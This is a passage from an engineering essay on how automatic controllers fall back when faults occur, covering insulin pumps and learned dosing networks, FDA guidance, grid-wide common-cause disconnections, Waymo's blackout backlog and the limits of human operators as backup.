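The first two triggers don't require an estimate of the algorithm's confidence. If the pump has delivered its maximum for four hours, there is probably a problem the algorithm can't detect, such as a leaking tube, a meal the user forgot to enter or a sensor that reads too high. A fingerstick blood test then provides a separate measurement, much as the float switch did in the water tank. A similar trigger would suit a learned controller and could catch an error shared by every network in an ensemble.

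These triggers also show why the pump should fall back on a rate based on past delivery, which is a much safer guess than its last value. After four hours at the maximum, the last value is the maximum, so holding it would continue the most aggressive dosing the algorithm allows just when its data are in doubt.

The 670G skips Safe Basal for some faults. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, the pump leaves Auto Mode after an alarm for blocked insulin flow or for prolonged high glucose, and the user has to act. That makes sense for a blockage, since the pump can't deliver insulin through a blocked tube at any basal rate.

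### Why the fixed rate has a time limit

*Coming of age* (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016) reports that insulin requirements can vary from day to day between one-third and three times the usual amount. Suppose that the Safe Basal rate is 1 unit an hour and that each unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. If they need only a third of a unit an hour, perhaps after a long run, they receive a surplus of 1 unit in 90 minutes, which is eventually enough to lower their glucose from 120 mg/dL to 70, the bottom of the target range. Over an eight-hour night the surplus would be 5.3 units, which could be fatal without treatment.

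If they instead need 3 units an hour, perhaps because of an infection, they are 3 units short after 90 minutes and their glucose rises towards 270 mg/dL. That is unhealthy but seldom an emergency so soon. A fixed rate that is too high therefore becomes dangerous sooner than one that is too low, and the pump can't determine which error it is making while its sensor data are in doubt.

In manual mode, the pump delivers a basal rate that the user programmed in advance, which may suit the user's needs that day no better than Safe Basal did. The time limit helps only if it gets the user to check their glucose and take over.

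The pump can suspend insulin when glucose is low or about to become low, but Medtronic tells users who want this feature after leaving Auto Mode to switch it on themselves. The feature wouldn't work if the sensor has failed. But if the pump left Auto Mode because of high glucose and the sensor is fine, a sleeping user could lose a protection the pump could still provide.

Another closed-loop system has a different default. Under the trial protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, the pump returns to its preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes if the sensor or smartphone becomes unavailable. An earlier protocol, *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, explains that this limits both underdelivery and overdelivery of insulin. The pump makes the change itself, so a dead phone battery doesn't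 prevent it. If the link to the algorithm fails but the sensor still works, the pump's low-glucose feature can still interrupt delivery.

### What frequent exits cost

Leaving Auto Mode was routine for some users. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports an average of 5.8 exits a week in a trial with children aged 7 to 13. Prolonged high glucose was a leading cause. The children still spent a median of 80.6% of the time in Auto Mode and had no severe episodes of low glucose during the three-month study phase. The fallback seems to have worked as a safety mechanism, but families had to respond to it nearly every day.

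In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed people who started on the 670G at their clinic between May 2017 and May 2018. Of the 79 who provided follow-up data, at least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode by three months, and 33% by twelve. Of the 26 who had stopped by twelve months, 16 (62%) cited sensor problems, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

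Lal and colleagues describe alarms and sensor calibration as a major concern for patients. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many patients would have kept using a pump with fewer alarms. Few people quit between months three and twelve, which suggests that most who quit did so while they were still learning what using the pump involved.

Vigersky and colleagues, all of them Medtronic employees, report more favourable results. They analysed data from 51,254 users who had at least seven days of readings with Auto Mode on and seven with it off. On average, these users spent 70.3% of the time in Auto Mode. Their glucose was in the target range 69.9% of the time with Auto Mode on and 60.9% with it off. The difference was largest in children aged 7 to 13, at nearly 13 percentage points, though their time below 70 mg/dL rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.2%.

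This comparison doesn't show that Auto Mode caused the improvement, because the periods with it off were not a random sample. Prolonged high glucose can make the pump leave Auto Mode, so some high glucose that began under automatic control is counted in the results for manual control. People may also turn Auto Mode off when they are ill or have a bad sensor, and the analysis leaves out anyone who gave up within a week.

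A small amount of this can distort the result. Suppose Auto Mode had no effect, and glucose was in range about 67% of the time in either mode. If two out-of-range hours in every 100 shifted from automatic to manual periods, and two in-range hours shifted the other way, the whole nine-point gap would appear.

Automatic delivery is still likely to have a real benefit. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, a randomised trial of a research system with 36 adults, it raised median time in range from 61% to 69%. The trial tested a different algorithm and each treatment lasted only 12 days, but it avoided the problem of sicker or more troublesome days falling mostly under one treatment.

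If Auto Mode did cause all nine points, the average user in Vigersky and colleagues' data would lose about 38 minutes a day in the target range by spending time outside Auto Mode. Someone who gave it up completely would lose about another 90 minutes a day. The harm from a fallback, *F* in the earlier calculation, therefore has to include the chance that a tired user turns the controller off for good. A designer who counts only the harm during each exit will make the triggers too sensitive.

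### Fewer exits on the 780G

Medtronic's later pump, the 780G, also uses conventional control but leaves automatic mode much less often. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports a trial of the newer type of algorithm in adolescents and adults. *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* covers everyday use of the pump.

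| System and users | Time in automatic mode | Exits per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| 670G, children in a trial | 80.6% | 5.8 |
| 670G, everyday US users | 70.3% | – |
| 780G type of algorithm, adolescents and adults in a trial | Over 94% | 1.2 |
| 780G, everyday users in Egypt | 85.3% | 1.0 |

These groups differ in age, country and the support they received, so the table can't show how much of the change is due to the pump. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes better evidence from FLAIR, a randomised trial that compared the 670G directly with the newer system in adolescents and young adults. The newer system kept glucose in range for longer with fewer alerts, and time with low glucose was similar.

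On the 670G, four hours at maximum basal delivery triggers Safe Basal. When the 780G reaches its maximum, it can instead give an automatic correction dose if the sensor reads above 6.7 mmol/L (about 120 mg/dL) and the calculated dose is large enough, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by diabetes specialists. Correcting high glucose earlier should prevent some of the exits that high glucose used to cause. But it also makes a falsely high sensor reading more dangerous, because the pump may give extra insulin to someone who doesn't need it. Time with low glucose was similar in FLAIR, which is reassuring about this risk, at least for people whose sensors mostly worked.

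In the trial of the newer algorithm, missed calibrations caused 0.3 exits per person per week, expired sensors caused 0.2, and users turned automatic mode off themselves another 0.3 times. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* notes that the 780G can now use a sensor that needs no finger-stick calibration, which should eliminate most of the exits caused by missed calibrations. About a quarter of the exits in the trial happened overnight, so fewer people will also have to get up to prick a finger.

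Other manufacturers' systems are hard to rank by how often they leave automatic mode. The research system in the randomised trial of 36 adults was operational 90.2% of the time, but that isn't the same measure as time in Auto Mode. A pump that quietly returns to its programmed rate for 20 minutes and then resumes automatic dosing might not record this as an exit. A fair comparison would count every minute on a fixed rate, whatever the manufacturer calls it, and every time the user had to do something.

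### Neural networks that set the dose

Some research systems use machine learning to dose insulin. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, including two of neural networks that learned to imitate a conventional controller. Networks trained this way cannot discover a better strategy, but engineers can check every dose against the original controller's.

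The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas learned from about 4.5 million simulated days of the original controller's decisions. In the trial, adults used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel. Glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.3% with the original. Given the same inputs, the two controllers' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. The network computed each dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for the original, which would make it easier to run on a small device.

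Six adults used a second system, AIDANET, at home for a week while researchers monitored them remotely. It needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. An extra dose would be most dangerous in that range, so this result is more useful than the average difference.

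Because the two controllers match closely, a pump system could run both and use the original whenever they disagree. A phone could easily do this, but a chip with room for only 11 kilobytes couldn't, so it would need a simpler check, such as a fixed maximum dose and an independent low-glucose cut-off. Neither safeguard would help if the sensor were wrong, because both controllers would then give the same wrong dose.

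Some systems include a learned component in the safeguard. Rodrigues and colleagues describe an exercise-aware system in which a neural network predicts low glucose and suspends insulin. Time below range during a 12-hour clinic session was 1.3%, against 2.5% for a comparison system, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both systems used this network, so the trial couldn't show whether it helped.

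PEPPER, an adaptive system that recommends meal doses, is unusual because its trial recorded how often safety limits constrained the recommendations. The median was 5% of recommendations per participant. That figure would be more useful if researchers also knew how many of the constrained doses would have been safe without the limits.

Dosing for unannounced meals is harder. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects meals from glucose data and delivers insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, but 16.6% of its detections were false. The basal controller can partly correct the high glucose that follows a missed meal, but insulin delivered for a meal that didn't happen can't be withdrawn. A cautious designer would therefore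 have the controller deliver only part of the estimated dose until further readings confirm the meal.

The imitation trials mainly tested whether the networks could match existing controllers under supervision. They were too short and small to show how a network handles an unfamiliar combination of illness, exercise and sensor error. Until someone tests that, a learned pump controller should have a fallback at least as conservative as the 670G's.

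### What the FDA asks of a fallback

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these pumps as physiologic closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment automatically using measurements from the patient. Its nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

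In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to design devices that detect unsafe conditions, and to describe every fallback mode when they apply for approval. A fallback must not obstruct a user who is trying to take over. If it relies on the user, the manufacturer should consider how quickly that person can react, whether they have access to the controls and what training they need. In the FDA's example, a drug-delivery device whose sensor becomes disconnected alerts the user and continues at a predetermined level, a pattern that Safe Basal also follows.

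The device should also show why it changed mode, how much drug it has delivered, how the patient's vital signs have changed and how to fix the problem, so that the user can take over safely. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, an insulin pump could deliver a second dose on top of an unrecorded injection.

Manufacturers should test the fallback as well as the controller. They should verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback requires, and record how users respond to real faults during clinical studies. If the instructions rely on a person to notice danger and intervene, the FDA wants test evidence that this is adequate protection. A test with alert volunteers in an office wouldn't meet that standard, because a pump's user may be asleep.

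The guidance covers machine learning in much less detail. It calls for a description of the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, but gives no specific recommendations on machine-learning design and refers manufacturers to the agency for advice. It sets no confidence threshold for a learned controller. A new FDA quality-management rule, in effect since 2 February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones, so the change does little to settle how a learned controller should fall back.

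### Ventilators and anaesthesia machines

Closed-loop ventilators need a different default, because a patient who can't breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes if the machine stops. The part that moves air has to keep working after a fault. If only the oxygen sensor fails, the machine can keep delivering breaths, switch to a fixed oxygen concentration and alert a clinician. The FDA says that a system delivering oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, roughly the concentration in ordinary air.

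That floor prevents the worst error but doesn't treat the patient. A patient who needed 60% oxygen a minute ago could deteriorate quickly at 21%. Holding 60% would usually be better for a few minutes, and a clinician might raise it for an adult. Too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes, so the same choice could be wrong for that patient. The fallback setting therefore has to depend on the patient, and someone should choose it before the sensor fails.

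In anaesthesia, too little drug may let the patient wake during surgery, and too much can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A specialist is normally in the room, so calling a person is far more practical than it is for an insulin pump at home, but the machine still has to deliver something until the specialist responds. Holding the last rate may be reasonable in the middle of an operation. While the patient is losing consciousness, however, the rate may be several times higher and holding it could cause an overdose, so the machine needs a separate fallback for each phase.

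Automatic control can also hide how ill a patient has become. The FDA warns that a device may keep a vital sign stable by changing the treatment, so the usual alarm never sounds. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a controller keeps their blood pressure normal by steadily raising the dose of a drug. If the sensor then fails and the pump drops to a preset rate, the pressure could collapse within minutes. In this case, keeping the last rate is safer than switching to the preset one, and the clinician needs to see the rising dose long before the handover.

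## When many units take the same default at once

An insulin pump that drops to a fixed rate affects only its wearer, but many other controllers share a power grid or a street network. A fallback that is safe for one of them can be dangerous when hundreds use it in the same minute. Engineers call an event that triggers all these fallbacks a common cause.

Testing one unit at a time will rarely reveal this problem. Suppose each of 500 vehicles needs a person's help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average five need help at once, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in ten million. Now add a shared event, such as a power cut, that makes all the vehicles need help at once 0.1% of the time. Each vehicle now needs help about 1.1% of the time, a change that a test of one vehicle would hardly detect. But the chance that more than 20 need help at once rises to about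 one in a thousand, at least 10,000 times higher than before.

### Solar inverters and the Blue Cut fire

The best-documented example involved conventional power electronics, not AI. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire spread towards a group of high-voltage lines in Southern California. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, counted 15 faults on those lines that day in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). Protective equipment cleared all of them normally. The worst was a short circuit between two conductors at 11:45. It lasted about 42 milliseconds, and the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar generation.

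The solar plants' inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid, had stopped supplying power in response to the fault, though the fault itself had not cut off any of the plants. Some inverters tripped, meaning they shut down and waited about five minutes before restarting. Others paused but stayed connected.

| What the inverters did | Approximate loss | Remedy |
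|---|---|---|
| Tripped because they measured a frequency below 57 Hz | 700 MW | Wait 5 seconds before tripping, and restart after 150 seconds |
| Paused because the voltage was too low | 450 MW | Return to full output within 5 seconds |
| Tripped on excess current after starting to pause | 100 MW | Manufacturers were still looking for the cause in 2017 |

The largest group of inverters had miscalculated the frequency, which never fell below 59.867 Hz. A fault can make the voltage wave jump forwards or backwards, which can cause a controller that times the wave over a very short period to miscalculate the frequency. At 60 Hz, one cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds. If a jump delays the end of a cycle by 1 millisecond, a controller that times only that cycle computes 56.6 Hz. If the controller timed the wave over five seconds, the same jump would change the result by about 0.01 Hz. The inverters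 tripped after 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle.

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) reports that the event affected 26 solar developments with inverters from 10 manufacturers. The inverters still responded the same way, partly because the manufacturers had worked from the same rules. NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or less, which meant that inverters were allowed to disconnect, but many manufacturers thought they had to. Many also used default settings from a standard for small generators on local networks, where disconnecting quickly is often safer. Large solar plants on the transmission grid ended up with the same defaults.

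The grid's frequency recovered from the loss in about seven minutes. But NERC's task force found ten more events of this kind by May 2017, and simulated what could happen with more solar power. In the worst case, a single fault affected about 7,200 MW. If all of it tripped, the frequency fell to about 59.37 Hz, low enough for automatic equipment to start cutting off customers. If the same inverters paused and returned to full output within a second, the frequency fell only to about 59.84 Hz. A parallel study with a different grid model found a smaller drop, to a minimum of 59.62 Hz, with 5,563 MW tripping.

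The remedy is ride-through, in which a unit stays connected and keeps working during a brief disturbance. Longer delays and faster recovery mostly required only changes to settings, but some older inverters couldn't keep supplying current at low voltage. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement, and other manufacturers had gone out of business. Solar plants also kept dropping out. NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) describes two more cases in Southern California, and Western Power Pool's *Power Insights Podcast Episode 2* discusses a later one in which the grid lost about 1,000 MW.

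### Data centres that leave the grid

Eight years after Blue Cut, the grid had the same problem with consumers of electricity. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 MW on 10 July 2024. Some of the data centres may have been running AI workloads, but conventional power controls disconnected them.

It began when a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried three times to reconnect it, in case the fault had gone away. The two ends of the line acted separately on the second and third attempts. Because the fault was permanent, the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted 66 milliseconds or less and caused a dip in voltage.

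Data centres have batteries that can carry them through a dip like this, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup generators until someone reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

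Each automatic system did what its designers intended. It is sensible for a line to try reconnecting because many faults are temporary, and for a data centre to treat repeated dips as a sign that the supply is unreliable. But if the line had tried to reconnect only once, the data centres would have counted two dips, one short of the three needed to trigger a response. The operators of the line and the data centres had each chosen a default without considering the other's.

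Frequency and voltage rise when demand disappears. In 2024 they stayed within tolerable limits, though operators had to switch off some equipment to bring the voltage down. A much larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the operator of the regional grid, a line failure led data centres to disconnect 2,970 MW of demand, and the resulting rise in voltage led other data centres to disconnect another 1,099 MW. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest it has experienced. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

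For each data centre, the harm from this fallback (*F* in the earlier calculation) is close to zero, because its own generators keep the servers running. It is a good fail-operational design for the building, and the owner should use it at the slightest doubt. But *F* leaves out the harm to everyone else on the grid, which depends on how many others disconnect at the same time. A hundred data centres disconnecting together could damage equipment or cause further disconnections, even though the effect of any one is trivial. The owners have little reason to change their settings unless the grid operator or a regulator requires it.

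As of August 2026, data centres faced no binding federal ride-through requirement. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for wind and solar inverters in 2019. On 16 July 2026, six days before the record event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads. NERC must submit a first set by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

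### Waymo vehicles in a power cut

Waymo's robotaxis are an example that does involve AI. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

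Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission gives more detail. The first signals failed around noon, and the vehicles had no notable difficulty for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose sharply and response times grew. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. Waymo says that not all the stops were related to dark signals, since heavy traffic can also hold up a vehicle for two minutes.

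Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the commission its vehicles obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows that even a few instances can be serious. It describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo vehicle blocked its way. Another vehicle blocked a fire crew, and seven reports were about blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, so stopping new rides didn't clear the streets quickly.

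The city admits that its records are incomplete and that it can't always separate Waymo's effects from those of the power cut. Still, the hotline calls are strong evidence that, besides the vehicles waiting for Waymo's staff, there was a second overloaded queue of people waiting for the same staff to get the vehicles moved.

The power cut also affected the fallback. Waymo had begun recalling vehicles at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the outage knocked out mobile networks too. Waymo doesn't name lost connections as a cause of the stops, but a vehicle that needs a remote answer also needs a network. An earthquake could disable both the traffic lights and the network.

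### Why the queue grew so quickly

Even if every remote worker is attentive and skilled, a common cause can overwhelm them. Suppose 500 vehicles send a request at the same moment, each request takes 30 seconds, and 20 staff share the work. Clearing the queue takes

500 × 30 / 20 = 750 seconds,

or 12.5 minutes. The staff answer 20 vehicles at a time, so the average vehicle stands for 6.5 minutes, and 440 of the 500 stand for two minutes or more.

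In a power cut the queue keeps refilling, because each vehicle soon reaches another dark signal. Suppose each vehicle drives for five minutes between requests. The 20 staff can answer 40 requests a minute, so the queue settles when 200 vehicles are driving, which together send 40 requests a minute, and 300 are standing still. Each vehicle then waits 7.5 minutes for every five minutes of driving. In practice the waits could be longer, since stationary vehicles block others and may cause more requests.

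These numbers are invented, and Waymo's accounts don't include the number of requests that evening or the number of staff on duty. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. This may be plenty when requests are independent. If all 70 worked only on the 500 simultaneous requests, they could clear them in about three and a half minutes, but vehicles in every other city would have to wait.

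### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, so that vehicles there need less confirmation at dark signals. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Both seem likely to help in another power cut. They may not help much if something else makes many vehicles wait at once, so an alert based on the total number of waiting vehicles would also be useful.

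ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that, after the earlier power cut, Waymo vehicles also contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the utilities commission both said they were looking into the December outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Neither appears to have published a formal finding. The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 1 July as the start date for their emergency provisions. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to California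 DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also declare an area off limits. A company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

The 30-second rule addresses the hotline problem. The two-minute rule will be harder to meet in conditions like those of December 2025, because vehicles that a company directs to leave may be stuck behind one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff may need to free particular vehicles first. A system that treats every vehicle as a separate case and answers requests in the order they arrive could spend its time on vehicles that can't move yet.

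### Remedies and their risks

Letting vehicles handle simple cases themselves would shorten Waymo's queue the most. In the example with repeated dark signals, if the vehicles handled nine out of ten signals without asking, requests would fall to about 10 a minute. The staff can answer 40 a minute, so the queue would almost disappear. Achieving this by adding staff alone would take at least 46 people instead of 20.

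Skipping the human check is risky because the check sometimes prevents a mistake, and every vehicle runs similar software. If the vehicles cross 7,000 dark signals in a day without confirmation and misjudge 0.1% of them, they make seven dangerous crossings. Marking a blackout area adds another risk, because a wrong mark would make every vehicle in the area less cautious at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from California freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, which the agency called "an imminent hazard to public safety". In those cases the vehicles needed more caution, so a general instruction to ask less often would be a mistake.

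Ride-through works well when most disturbances are brief and a false alarm can be told from a real danger after a few seconds. A learned controller could use it too, by falling back only if its confidence stays low for several readings. But if the danger is real, the unit remains exposed during the wait. In the earlier tank example, waiting five seconds to confirm a reading would lower the safe switch level by 10 centimetres. A plant without that margin can't safely wait.

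Staggering is most useful when units return. If 1,260 MW of data centres came back in the same second, the grid would have to supply that much more power immediately, whereas a return spread over 30 minutes would add only 42 MW each minute. NERC recommends that grid operators agree on reconnection rates with large customers. A fixed restart delay, such as the 150 seconds for inverters, can cause units that trip together to restart together. Adding a random delay to each unit avoids this, but some will be out of service for longer.

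Staggering the departures is riskier. In July 2026 the first data centres to leave the grid raised the voltage, which caused others to leave. In 2024 the two ends of the line made their later attempts to reconnect at different times, so two attempts at each end caused four voltage dips instead of two.

Limiting how many units share one trigger is the most general protection, since it doesn't require anyone to predict the cause. Grid operators already keep enough reserve to cover the largest single loss they plan for. They should count all the plants that could respond to the same fault as one loss, whoever owns them. A robotaxi company can do a similar calculation. Twenty staff can clear 80 simultaneous requests of 30 seconds each in two minutes. If 500 vehicles in one area could all ask at once, the company needs more staff, fewer vehicles or fewer reasons for vehicles to ask. The DMV's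 new rules let the agency restrict the size, location and speed of a company's fleet when public safety requires it, according to CDLLife.

Owners can also divide the units among several designs or settings, but Blue Cut shows that different brands may still share a default. Real diversity also takes more testing. If one AI component needs 300 error-free trials in each scenario, three different components need 900, and an owner who can't run that many may end up with three poorly tested controllers.

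If the common cause is predictable, the operator can withdraw the units before it arrives. Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of heavy rain and very high tides in November 2026 (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). An early pause lets vehicles park while roads, networks and staff are still available. However, passengers lose the service even if the storm turns out to be mild, and people who depend on it may need it most in bad weather. Early withdrawal also doesn't help with an earthquake or a substation fire, which give no such warning.

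## When the fallback is a person

A call to an operator can fail even when the operator has no other calls to handle. To take over from a machine, a person has to notice the call, have enough time to respond, understand what the plant is doing, have practised the necessary skill and have controls and displays that still work. An AI component that calls an operator when it is uncertain depends on all of these, usually when something has already gone wrong.

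### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why people struggle as the fallback. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Without the easy work, the operator gets less practice for the hard cases that remain.

Manual skill fades first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and sets it oscillating. After years of watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. The plant is also likely to be malfunctioning by the time the automation hands over control, so it is hard for the operator to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their last correction.

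Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing now and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone who has to act within a minute of an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

Asking the operator to watch the automation closely doesn't solve this. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as the pump did in the earlier example of the bleeding patient. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to "fail obviously". She concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

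The paper is an argument that draws on earlier studies, not an experiment, and its examples come from process plants and flight decks. Nearly 30 years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. Machine learning probably makes one of them worse. Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow. Nobody could follow BCOOLER, the cooling controller described earlier, which had about a minute to compare some 100,000 candidate actions using ten neural networks.

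### A time budget

Suppose a tank will overflow in 4 minutes when the AI component calls an operator. The operator takes 0.5 minutes to notice the call, 2 to diagnose the problem and 1 to act, and the plant takes another minute to respond:

0.5 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.5 minutes.

The tank overflows half a minute before the operator's action takes effect, although the operator has made no mistake.

The controller therefore has to take a holding action first. If it cuts the rate of rise by a quarter as it calls the operator, the tank takes 5 minutes 20 seconds to fill, which leaves 50 seconds to spare. That margin is small given how much people's response times vary. If the diagnosis takes 4 minutes instead of 2, the total is 6.5 minutes and the operator is too late again. Halving the rate of rise would give the operator 8 minutes. Designers should do this calculation with the slowest response they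 are prepared to plan for, because many operators will be slower than average.

Operators can also save time by acting before diagnosing. Bainbridge suggests that they can "buy time" with responses practised until automatic. In the tank example, an operator who closes the inlet immediately needs only 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 minutes and can work out the cause afterwards. This is a good plan only if closing the inlet is safe for every fault that could have set off the alarm.

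For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut down by itself. It should therefore call a person only when the process can wait several minutes or something else can hold it steady in the meantime.

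### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators had about five hours to respond before flammable liquid escaped from a pipe in the flare system and exploded. The refinery's control system was conventional, with no AI component.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, attributes the accident partly to a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. An overview of the process might have shown the operators that liquid was entering part of the plant and not leaving it, but their displays didn't provide one.

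According to the official investigation, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took five seconds to read and acknowledge, the 25 alarms in an average minute would take 125 seconds. The operators had only 120 seconds between them each minute, so they would have had no time left for diagnosis.

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, published guidance on alarm systems that set targets for how many alarms an operator should receive. The targets are an average of less than one every 10 minutes in steady operation and no more than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset, compared with about 250 in 10 minutes at Milford Haven.

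These targets cover all the alarms an operator receives, so an AI component that calls for help every 10 minutes would use up the allowance for steady operation. The attention budget in the French grid competition put a similar limit on AI agents, but there the operator received no other calls. In a real upset, the AI component's call may arrive among hundreds of other alarms with the same cause. Grouping the alarms under that cause would help much more than adding another one. At Milford Haven, a single message that the valve was shown as open but had no flow through it would have helped operators more than dozens of separate level and pressure alarms.

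The Health and Safety Executive also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. People are often tempted to do this when stopping is expensive and each new problem looks manageable. A rule written in advance, such as "shut down if the liquid balance is still unexplained after 20 minutes", leaves tired people with less to decide during an emergency.

### Air France 447

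On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot, which was conventional automation and not AI, disconnected and left two copilots in control. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators, gives the sequence:

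| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 1½ min | The captain returns from his rest |
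| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is so steep that the wings lose much of their lift. The aircraft took less than a minute to leave the range of conditions in which it could fly safely, and nobody on board survived.

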